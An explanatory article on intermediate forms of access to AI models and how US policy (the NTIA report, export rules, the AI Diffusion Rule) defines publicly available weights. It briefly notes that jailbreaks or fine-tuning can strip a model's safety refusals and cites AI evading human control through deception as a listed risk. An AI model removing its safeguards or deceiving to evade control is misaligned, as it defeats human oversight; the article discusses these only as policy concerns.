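# Fine-tuning APIs and gated weight downloads: access to AI models between serving and release

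## The range of access between a served model and released weights

An AI developer can keep a trained model on its own servers and sell answers over the internet, or it can publish the model's files so that anyone can copy and run them. Several arrangements lie in between. Some providers retrain a model for customers who never receive its files. Some developers offer a download only to people who accept a licence or fill in a form, and some give selected researchers deeper access than the public gets. Rules on AI sometimes depend on whether a model is "available" to the public, which is hard to decide for these intermediate arrangements.

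### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are the model's weights. The developer sets them through training, which means running the model on a huge number of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing because they are just files.

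Inference is the use of a model after training. With an inference API (application programming interface), a customer's program sends an input to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the output. The weights stay on those servers. A chat application works the same way, except that the user types the input into a text box.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* illustrates it with a chatbot named Marv, which is supposed to be factual but sarcastic. Before fine-tuning, the model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris". The customer wants "Paris, as if everyone doesn't know that already", so they put that answer in a training file with similar ones about the author of *Romeo and Juliet* and the distance to the Moon. After training on enough such examples, the model produces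 the sarcastic style more reliably, including on questions that are not in the file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. A customer could also ask for sarcasm in the prompt, but a prompt does not change the weights, so the request would have to be included again in each new conversation.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Other methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used version, the extra weights form two thin matrices, B and A. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. This reduction is why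 people who could never train a model from scratch can fine-tune one. An adapter works only with the original model, so someone who has just the adapter cannot run the fine-tuned model.

Developers also use further training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. This safety training changes the same weights that fine-tuning does, so later training can weaken its effects. Other safeguards, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, run outside the model on the provider's servers. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model may weaken the refusals, but the provider can still filter the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs.

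### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report described three consequences of making weights "widely available", its term for openly released weights.

Users can customise the model in ways the developer did not plan for. They can fine-tune it on new data, such as text in a language that was scarce in the original training data. Without new data, they can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware (quantisation), remove some weights (pruning), or merge several models into one. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. A hostile user can also fine-tune the safeguards away and share the modified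 model.

The developer also can no longer control or see how people use the model, and it cannot withdraw access. Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, can take a model down, but people who already have the files can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts but not with a downloaded copy: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The paper argues against releasing the weights of the most capable models, but the list holds whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

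Finally, users can run the model on their own machines or on machines they rent. A hospital or a bank can then work with confidential records without sending them to the developer, but the developer also cannot see when someone misuses the model.

Releasing a model's weights brings all of these consequences at once, but some can also occur without a release. The NTIA noted that users of closed models can get round safeguards, either with clever prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning the model through an API. Customisation therefore does not require a release. A comparison of the arrangements in the middle of the range has to consider each consequence separately.

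### Five properties

Running a model on one's own machines requires *possession*. A user possesses a model if they hold a complete working copy of its weights on hardware they control, whether owned or rented. An adapter alone does not count.

Customisation requires *modifiability*, the user's ability to change the model's weights and so its behaviour in later conversations. Prompting does not count because it leaves the weights unchanged. Modifiability comes in degrees, since a host may offer one or two training methods and limit the data, while someone with a copy of the weights can change them in any way their skill and hardware allow.

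A developer's control over access to a model and its view of how the model is used, which the NTIA treated together, are better considered separately. *Revocability* means that the developer can actually stop a user from running a model the user already has access to. A licence that requires the user to delete the files does not make access revocable, because the copy still works if the user ignores the requirement. *Visibility* means that the developer can see how people use the model, including their inputs, the outputs and any data they use for fine-tuning. A list of everyone who downloaded a file shows who received the model but not what they did with it. Hosting lets a developer monitor and investigate use, which requires visibility, and cut customers off, which requires revocability.

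The word "widely" refers to *reach*, the set of people who can get access under the developer's conditions. Those conditions may include payment, an account, a minimum age, residence in a supported country, a signed licence or personal selection. If a developer gave its weights only to vetted researchers, an example the NTIA also used, those researchers would possess the weights, but the reach would be very small.

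The five properties are related. A user who possesses a model can modify it at will, and the developer can neither take it back nor monitor its use. The developer also has less control over reach, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. When users don't possess the model, the other properties can vary. The host may allow or forbid modification, and may give access to everyone or to only a dozen people. This is why the forms of access in the middle of the range differ so much.

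The table puts six common arrangements in rough order of how much the developer lets go.

| Arrangement | Possession | Reach | Modifiability | Revocability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | No | Usually anyone with an account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inference API | No | Usually any paying customer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | Customers the provider admits | Yes, by the methods on offer | Yes | Yes, including training data |
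| Structured research access | Usually no | Selected researchers | Varies with the agreement | Yes, while the developer hosts | Usually yes |
| Gated weights | Yes | People who accept the terms or win approval, and anyone they pass the files to | Yes, without limit | No | No, though the developer may know who downloaded |
| Open download | Yes | Anyone | Yes, without limit | No | No |

A chat interface and an inference API are nearly the same by these properties, but the API is more powerful in practice because a program can send thousands of requests in the time it takes a person to type one.

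Hosted fine-tuning differs from both a served model and released weights mainly in how far the customer can modify the model. The customer uploads examples, the provider uses them to change the weights, and the customer receives a name for calling the new model. The provider keeps control of access. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only as long as their base models do. A customer's version of GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity.

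Structured research access, in which the developer chooses how deep the access goes and who receives it, cannot be described as a single level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator works with inputs and outputs and gets minimal information about the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's inner workings and gets comprehensive information about it. Grey-box access falls between the two.

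*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users can often download gated weights from Hugging Face just by agreeing to share their username and email address with the model's author. Some model authors ask for more information or for agreement to specific terms.

### From one scale to several variables

Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, proposed six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. She drew them from systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. Earlier debate over the release of AI models had often treated them as either open or closed. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their developers have less control over risks.

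Solaiman's cases show that a model's position on the scale could be unstable. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, using the time to study possible harms. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022, offering a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days later. Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. She called it an unreliable technical mechanism for downloads, since people share files with colleagues, but still counted it as a barrier.

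The gradient is still in use. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives its own definitions of closed and open-weight models and matches them to two of Solaiman's categories, hosted access and downloadable weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a related seven-step scale, on which fine-tuning through an API is a separate step just before downloadable weights. According to the same table, people often call that step and every earlier one "closed", so the term covers both a model that a customer has fine-tuned and one that no outsider has ever used.

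A deeper problem with a single scale is that access varies in more than one way. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, granted that talk of a spectrum had improved on "open versus closed", but warned that it falsely suggests each further step of access adds to what people can do in a regular way that is the same in every field. They split access into three questions: which part of the model the developer shares (weights, code, training data), what the recipient may do with it (query, inspect, fine-tune or modify it), and who the recipient is. The row for structured research access is an example. A researcher with white-box access sees more of a model than any fine-tuning customer does, but far fewer people have that access, so whether it counts as more or less open depends on which question one is asking. Staged release fits the 2023 scale no better, since it is a timetable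 for moving along the scale rather than a position on it.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Beyond Release* (2025) that a release decision determines whether a model is available, but people can't use an available model until it is also accessible to them. They grouped the variables that determine accessibility along three axes. Resourcing covers hardware, hosting and the cost of running or adapting a model. Technical usability includes interfaces, APIs, the ability to fine-tune, age and country restrictions, and the skill a user needs. Utility covers what the model can do once someone can run it, such as the languages it handles and the length of text it accepts.

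They tried this out on four leading models of early 2025. Two had downloadable weights (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3) and two did not (OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The four looked much alike in technical usability. The comparison lists an API, some way to fine-tune and a customised or restrictive licence for each. They differed more in the resources needed to use them. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the Llama weights, but running them took at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing about $200,000, even at reduced precision. Claude required no such hardware and cost $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. In a talk that May, published as *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman asked her audience who had used a language model through a text box and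 who had run one themselves, and far fewer people raised their hands for running one.

*Beyond Release* keeps the gradient as a description of availability but abandons the idea that one position on one scale can represent the benefits and risks of a release. The paper lists benefits and risks for each variable but offers no way to combine them, or to weigh a cheap interface against a downloadable file. It does, however, expose a limit of the five properties. Reach, as defined above, counts the people whom the developer's conditions let in, whether or not they have $200,000 for processors. They don't always need that money, because other companies downloaded Llama 3.1 and sold access to it through their own APIs, at about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. A customer of such a company uses an open-weight model in the same way as a closed one, except that the hosting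 company, not Meta, can watch the traffic and cut the customer off.

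## What the NTIA meant by widely available weights

The NTIA took the phrase "widely available" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order did not define availability, but gave one example, weights "publicly posted on the internet". It mentioned benefits to innovation and security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NTIA, had 270 days to consult the public and report to the President.

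The order did define a dual-use foundation model, as one that has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and works across many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still counts. The definition doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are widely available. Because it covers models that are easy to modify, fine-tuning matters to whether a model is dual-use even if nobody outside the company can download it.

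### What the NTIA asked and what it heard

On 26 February 2024 the NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024). It acknowledged that "openness" and "wide availability" were "terms without clear definition or consensus", and first asked how to define them. In follow-up questions, it asked whether to use a level of distribution, suggesting 10,000 entities, a million entities or open publication as possible thresholds, and whether web applications, APIs and local hosting differ in their benefits and risks. The NTIA received 332 written comments.

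A numerical threshold would be hard to apply. Nobody can count the copies of a file shared privately, and by the time the millionth user has a copy, it is too late to decide whether to release the weights. Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, a comment for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, opposed counting either downloads or the entities that offer them. He suggested borrowing from US tax rules, under which tax-exempt organisations can make certain documents "widely available" online. The organisation must tell people that the document is available and how to download it, provide it in a format that allows an exact copy, and let anyone open it without a fee or special hardware or software.

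Under Castro's approach, weights on a developer's own website or in a public Hugging Face repository are widely available even if few people download them. He says a gated model should also count if the platform approves requests automatically, which implies that it should not count if the developer reads each request and admits only some people. The tax test fits weights imperfectly because anyone who can open a tax return can read it, whereas someone with an ordinary computer may be able to download a very large model but not run it. Read strictly, the condition about special hardware could exclude the most capable models. Castro's shorter definition, weights that are "freely accessible on the Internet", avoids this problem.

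Hugging Face (2024) wanted the NTIA to consider which kinds of people can get a model (the breadth of access) as well as how many (its scale). An independent body could use gating to admit researchers from many backgrounds while keeping the total small. An API, by contrast, can greatly increase the number of people who use a model without giving any of them the weights, so a count of users would measure the availability of the model but not of its weights.

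In a comment that the NTIA quoted in its report, GitHub, a platform for sharing code, wrote that "the default state is obscurity" even for material posted publicly, and that whether people find it depends largely on online platforms. On this view, a model could become widely available months after its release because a platform started to promote it. That is a fair description of how files spread, but it would make a poor legal test because a developer could not know at release whether the model would meet it.

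Others doubted that a single threshold would be useful. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, answered the question about thresholds in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) without giving a number. It asked for an assessment of each model's risks and benefits, with openness as one factor. It also cited a scale of access that had a separate step for fine-tuning through an API. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, questioned the word "open". They compared releasing only the weights to freeware, which people can download for free but without the source code that comes with open-source software. They thought a truly open AI system would need documentation, training code and at least detailed information about the data.

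### The definition, part by part

The glossary of the July 2024 report defines a dual-use foundation model with widely available weights as one whose weights "have been released openly to the public", whether people can download them from the internet or get them "through other mechanisms". The NTIA used "open foundation model" as a synonym, despite Public Knowledge's objection. The definition has four elements: an object (the weights), an act (open release), recipients (the public) and a means (a download or something else).

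The definition concerns weights, so it excludes chat services and inference APIs, however many people use them. The glossary distinguishes the weights of the original model from those of fine-tuned versions and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). A company can therefore release a base model openly and keep its own fine-tuned version closed, and the NTIA gave an example of this.

The glossary does not mention adapters. If a customer obtained an adapter for a closed model and posted it online, the public would have some weights but no model to run. The most natural reading is that the definition requires the weights of a complete model.

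The order's size limit also means that a model anyone can download may not be an "open foundation model" in the NTIA's sense. The NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its report, and acknowledged this as a limitation. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

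The words "released openly" do not specify who has to release the weights, so it is unclear whether they cover leaks. The NTIA's earlier request for comment asked about weights that became widely available "either inadvertently or purposely", so the term then included accidental releases. The final wording suggests a deliberate act, but a person who posts stolen weights on a public website also releases them openly. Including leaks fits the NTIA's concerns better, because a developer cannot recall leaked weights any more than it can recall weights it published.

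The NTIA's examples suggest that "openly" means "in public" rather than "without conditions". It named Meta among the developers with widely available weights and described Llama 2 as an open foundation model. Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy that, as Castro noted, forbids illegal activity and intentional deception, among other things. Evidently, a release can be open even if it restricts what people do with the weights. The example does not show whether a release can be open if it restricts who gets them.

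That question depends mostly on what "the public" means. The NTIA did not adopt either of the numbers it had suggested, but its list of ten factors for deciding which models to monitor included how many people, organisations and systems use a model or are affected by it. The number of users could therefore affect how closely the government monitors a model without affecting whether its weights count as widely available.

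Weights shared with a small group of chosen researchers are clearly not available to the public, and weights that anyone can download without restriction clearly are, but the definition gives no rule for the cases in between. A form that a platform approves automatically gives access to anyone who fills it in. A developer that reads each application might reject nearly everyone or almost no one. The NTIA did not adopt Castro's distinction between automatic and individual approval, and it did not say whether a minimum age or a list of excluded countries would make a difference.

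The glossary does not list the "other mechanisms," but mailing hard drives to anyone who asks would presumably qualify. The phrase keeps the definition from depending on one technology. It does not cover APIs, because the mechanism still has to release the weights. Hugging Face pointed out that attackers can extract some information about a model through its API, but one attacker's partial reconstruction would not be a release to the public.

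Of the five properties, the definition covers only possession and reach. This is enough for an ordinary download, since possession determines the other three. But a customer who can modify a model without possessing it has gained one of the main abilities the NTIA associated with released weights, and the definition does not account for this.

### Vetted researchers, licences and fine-tuning through an API

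The NTIA knew that its definition left many cases unsettled. It described openness as a spectrum and discussed several intermediate arrangements, but did not classify each of them as making weights widely available or not.

The NTIA's examples included weights given to vetted researchers but not to the general public, and staged release, in which the same model's weights could fall outside the definition at first and inside it later. Licences can restrict how people use and redistribute a model, and developers can combine them with structured access. But the NTIA warned that such licences can be hard to enforce, and it did not treat them as a substitute for withholding the weights.

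The NTIA described fine-tuning through an API as a way for "more technical actors" to get round a closed model's safeguards. It noted that providers can defend against this by moderating the data customers send and by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training. These defences do not work reliably once people have the weights.

It also considered government controls on closed services. Under the heading of restricting weights, it discussed a possible regime that would determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other applications. An appendix uses the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon as a worked example and lists four possible responses: do nothing, restrict open weights and access to closed models, restrict physical materials, or require security controls on API fine-tuning with certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

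A grid matches these responses to how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily they could get the materials. If a hobbyist could make it with materials from a local shop, the options include controls on fine-tuning. If it would take someone with a specialised master's degree and materials from a specialist supplier, with no legal restrictions, the grid offers limits on models or on materials instead. The NTIA presented this example to illustrate a decision process and recommended none of the thresholds. Still, the example shows that the agency could imagine regulating hosted fine-tuning without first classifying the model's weights as widely available.

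### Marginal risk and the advice to monitor

The report's main question was whether the government should restrict the release of weights. To answer it, the NTIA looked at marginal risk, the additional risk that widely available weights create compared with the alternatives. Garcia and colleagues had supported this approach, and the NTIA found that commenters generally agreed with it.

A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to differ in size between dual-use models with widely available weights and those without. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the dual-use definition. Finally, future releases had to add to the risk from models whose weights were already public, because a restriction can do little about files people have already copied. Benefits had to meet the same conditions.

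Suppose a new open model would explain how to carry out a certain attack. If people could get the same explanation from a search engine, or by jailbreaking a closed model, the release would add little marginal risk. Likewise, the easier it is for customers to strip the refusals from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, the smaller the marginal risk of releasing comparable weights. Poor screening by a closed provider would thus make an open release look better, even though the world would be more dangerous. But the NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that both kinds of risk need to be managed.

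The comparison with existing open models has a similar weakness. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if each added little. This is a reason to track the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. The NTIA's monitoring plan, with its indicators and thresholds for particular risks, would have partly done this.

The evidence in early 2024 varied by type of harm. SIIA cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The NTIA noted that the models behind such images had well under 10 billion parameters. Its definition therefore left out models responsible for one of the clearest harms from downloadable weights.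 The NTIA also concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could already find on the internet, though it expected that future models might.

Some commenters thought waiting was dangerous. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), written for the think tank CNAS, Withers stressed that nobody can recall released weights if a dangerous capability is discovered later. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, recommended in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) that the government prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

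The NTIA accepted that releases are irreversible. It did not think the evidence justified restrictions at that time, but it did not rule them out for the future. Restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to study advanced models, and could drive investment and talent abroad while developers in other countries went on releasing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. The agency instead recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for particular risks, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The government could then restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

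This plan relied on advance warning. Most research on what models can do used models that were already public, so proof of a danger might arrive only after the release that caused it. The NTIA therefore proposed watching the leading closed models for capabilities that open models would probably acquire later, and it called the interval the "policymaking runway". A note in the report's main chapter, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, collects commenters' estimates of its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta said that no general estimate was possible. If the runway is only a few months, the government has that long to detect a risk, agree on a response and find the legal authority for it. The NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to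 monitor many of these risks and respond effectively.

### The definition's standing since 2025

The NTIA wrote the definition for a report to the President. It never had legal force, and no developer's duties depended on it. Even under Executive Order 14110, as SIIA pointed out, developers' obligations applied to dual-use foundation models whether or not their weights were widely available. In export-control law, by contrast, the term "published" helps to determine whether the controls apply.

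President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he directed White House advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the rescinded one. That wording is broad enough to cover the NTIA's report, but the report contained no binding rules to repeal. Legislators and agencies can still adopt its definition, but they are not bound by it.

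Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal order on advanced AI since then, and it uses a different criterion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified testing process is to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. The order asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A model can qualify whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights, so the order can cover closed models that the NTIA's definition excludes.

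The administration has also required Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The phrase is close to the NTIA's, but it describes access for a restricted group and does not require anyone to release weights to the public.

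## Other legal tests of public availability

Unlike the NTIA's definition, the tests of public availability in export-control law and the EU's AI Act have legal force, and can determine whether a company needs a licence or has to prepare documents for regulators. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict exports of certain goods, software and technical knowledge. They don't apply to most things that are "published", and they treat encryption products more leniently if shops sell them to everyone. In January 2025 BIS applied the idea of publication to model weights, in a rule it has since repealed. The AI Act has its own test, for free and open-source models.

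### What counts as published

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Export Administration Regulations then stop applying to it, so nobody needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send it abroad. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. The firearm exception shows that regulators can keep control of a file already on a public website if they consider it dangerous enough.

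The section gives a non-exhaustive list of examples of publication, including subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a generally accessible conference, and posting on a public website. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal editors also counts if the sender intends it to become public once accepted.

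The definition requires both that the public can get the item and that those who get it are free to pass it on. The current wording dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and the Bureau (BIS) explained its interpretation in questions and answers under the same title. One question concerned a scientific conference that only invited researchers could attend. BIS would still consider it open if every technically qualified member of the public was eligible and the organisers chose among applicants by scientific competence or took the first to apply. They could also charge a fee reasonably related to the conference's costs. But if they forbade the audience to take notes or make any other personal record, the conference would not be open, and a paper given there would not count as published.

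This is why a ban on redistribution matters more under this test than a sign-up form. Suppose a developer asks for a name and an email address, lets anyone who gives them download the weights, and allows downloaders to share copies. The form resembles a subscription that anyone can take out, so the weights are probably published. If the developer drops the form but forbids downloaders to share the weights, the weights probably fail the test because there is a restriction on further dissemination, even though more people may end up with a copy. Under the NTIA's definition, which does not mention redistribution, the second release would seem at least as "widely available" as the first.

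Copyright makes the second case less certain. BIS does not treat copyright as a restriction on dissemination, since otherwise hardly any library book would count as published. A developer could therefore argue that its ban on redistribution only repeats what copyright law already forbids. But the comparison with books is weak, because a reader who may not photocopy a textbook can still explain to a colleague how the machine in it works, and export controls are about that kind of knowledge. Someone who may not copy a model's weights can pass on almost nothing, since the weights cannot be conveyed by explanation. The conference answer suggests that BIS would care about this difference, but BIS has not decided the point for model licences.

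A licence that forbids military applications but lets everyone share the files seems compatible with publication, because it restricts what people do with the weights and not who can have them. A licence that allows sharing only with people who accept the same terms is harder to classify, because it puts a condition on every later transfer. It is also doubtful whether selective approval is compatible with publication. The conference answer allows selection by competence where places are limited, but downloads are not limited in number, and a developer that turned away applicants from certain countries could hardly claim to offer the weights to any individual who wanted them.

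The test does not depend on how many people obtain an item. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time for the posting. BIS answered that technology posted this way is still published. GitHub's argument to the NTIA that public files start out in obscurity would therefore make no difference in export law. Another commenter pointed out that the definition doesn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws, so the status of leaked weights is as unsettled here as under the NTIA's wording.

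A developer's own transfer can also count as publication. BIS wrote that the EAR do not cover technology that becomes public through the transaction itself, so a researcher needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal. By the same reasoning, a developer that uploads weights to a public site abroad isn't making a controlled export, even if it would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a foreign customer. The regulation's examples go a little further and include submissions to researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends publication. A developer that gave weights to such researchers shortly before a planned public release might try to rely on this. Under the NTIA's definition, however, those weights would not have been widely available until the release.

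### The mass-market test for encryption

Publicly available encryption source code remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) until its owner notifies the government by email. The same rule applies to compiled software (object code) whose source code is public.

Encryption products whose code is secret can qualify for lighter treatment in another way. According to *Mass market*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they can move to a less restricted category "based on the way they are sold". The supplier must sell the product to the public without restriction, from stock, through retail channels such as shops, mail order or online sales. BIS considers the quantity sold, the price, the skill a buyer needs, the sales channels, the typical customer and any exclusionary practices of the supplier. Products sold only to businesses can qualify. Buyers must be able to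 install the product without substantial help and must not be able to change its cryptographic functions easily.

The deciding factor for mass-market status is unrestricted retail sale. A program can qualify without being published, even if its buyers pay for it, never see the source code and may not copy it. Mass-market products are still subject to the EAR but need no licence for most destinations. A supplier can also take such a product outside the EAR by giving it away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives the example of a smartphone app. Once the developer has classified the app as a mass-market product and filed the required report, it can offer the app as a free download, and the EAR no longer apply.

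In a January 2011 rule, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software* (2011), BIS reasoned that removing such free downloads from the regulations would have no effect on export policy, because any end user can already download publicly available software without restriction. This argument is strong for a file that is already out. It applies much less to whether a developer should be free to release a new one, which is the question that matters for model weights.

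BIS does not apply the mass-market test to AI models, but two features of its encryption rules offer a useful comparison. First, ease of modification counts against a product under the mass-market test, but it doesn't affect whether something counts as "published". Second, BIS warns that a product isn't publicly available merely because it contains or calls open-source code, since the product is a new item that needs its own assessment. The same problem arises when someone builds a private model from a public one, and in 2025 BIS addressed it for weights by setting a numerical threshold.

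### The AI Diffusion Rule and its exclusion of published weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused except for the United States' 18 closest partners, such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A licence exception covered many transfers to companies based in those places.

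The rule included a method for counting operations. In a simple network with N weights, the forward pass on one training example takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, takes about 4N. Training on D examples therefore takes about 6ND operations. For a language model, D is roughly the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, it would need 1.05 × 10^26, and the rule would control it.

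Later training, including fine-tuning, also counted. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished synthetic data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. Without this provision, a company could have trained a small model on the output of a very large one and reported only the small model's training.

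The entry did not control weights that were "published" as defined in § 734.7. BIS explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products, such as translation software, that the leading developers lack the expertise for. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks, cited the NTIA's report and promised to keep monitoring.

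A US company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian university, and BIS would normally have refused it. Under the exclusion, the same company could have posted the weights on a public website, where anyone in Brazil could download them, without asking BIS. BIS warned that a terrorist group that obtained such weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. The weights would be public only because the company posted them, so the futility of controlling files that everyone already has can't justify treating the two cases differently. BIS relied instead on its estimate that no open model was yet dangerous enough to need controls, which it would have had to revise as open models improved.

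Publishing a model could also remove controls on other developers' closed models. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed, using the best published methods, to match the most advanced published model. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have been controlled. The more capable open models became, the fewer closed models the entry would have covered. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

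BIS had a separate rule for models derived from published ones. A company could download open weights, train them further and keep the result secret, so the new weights would be unpublished even though most of their training was public. BIS left such a model uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a baseline amount of training, whichever was higher.

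Suppose the most capable published model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, by the most efficient published methods. A company trains it further with 2.2 × 10^25 operations and does not publish the result. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the general threshold. But the limit on further training is either 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the published model's total, whichever is higher. A quarter of the total is 2 × 10^25, so the limit is 2.5 × 10^25, and the company can export the new weights without a licence under this entry. If it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have needed a licence.

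BIS drafted the provision carelessly. The introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, which would have brought even the smaller of these two training runs under control. The text of the entry, which has legal force, gives 2.5 × 10^25. That figure makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the general threshold. The percentage refers to training operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One defines an operation, and the other describes the training needed to match the best published model. Both readings lead to the same baseline in the example, but they would differ for a company that started from an older or less efficient published model.

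Ordinary fine-tuning is far below these limits. Training a published model of 400 billion weights on another 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the fixed figure. The result would have stayed uncontrolled even if its owner never released it. Fine-tuning a closed model already above 10^26 operations would not have removed it from control, because the count included all earlier training.

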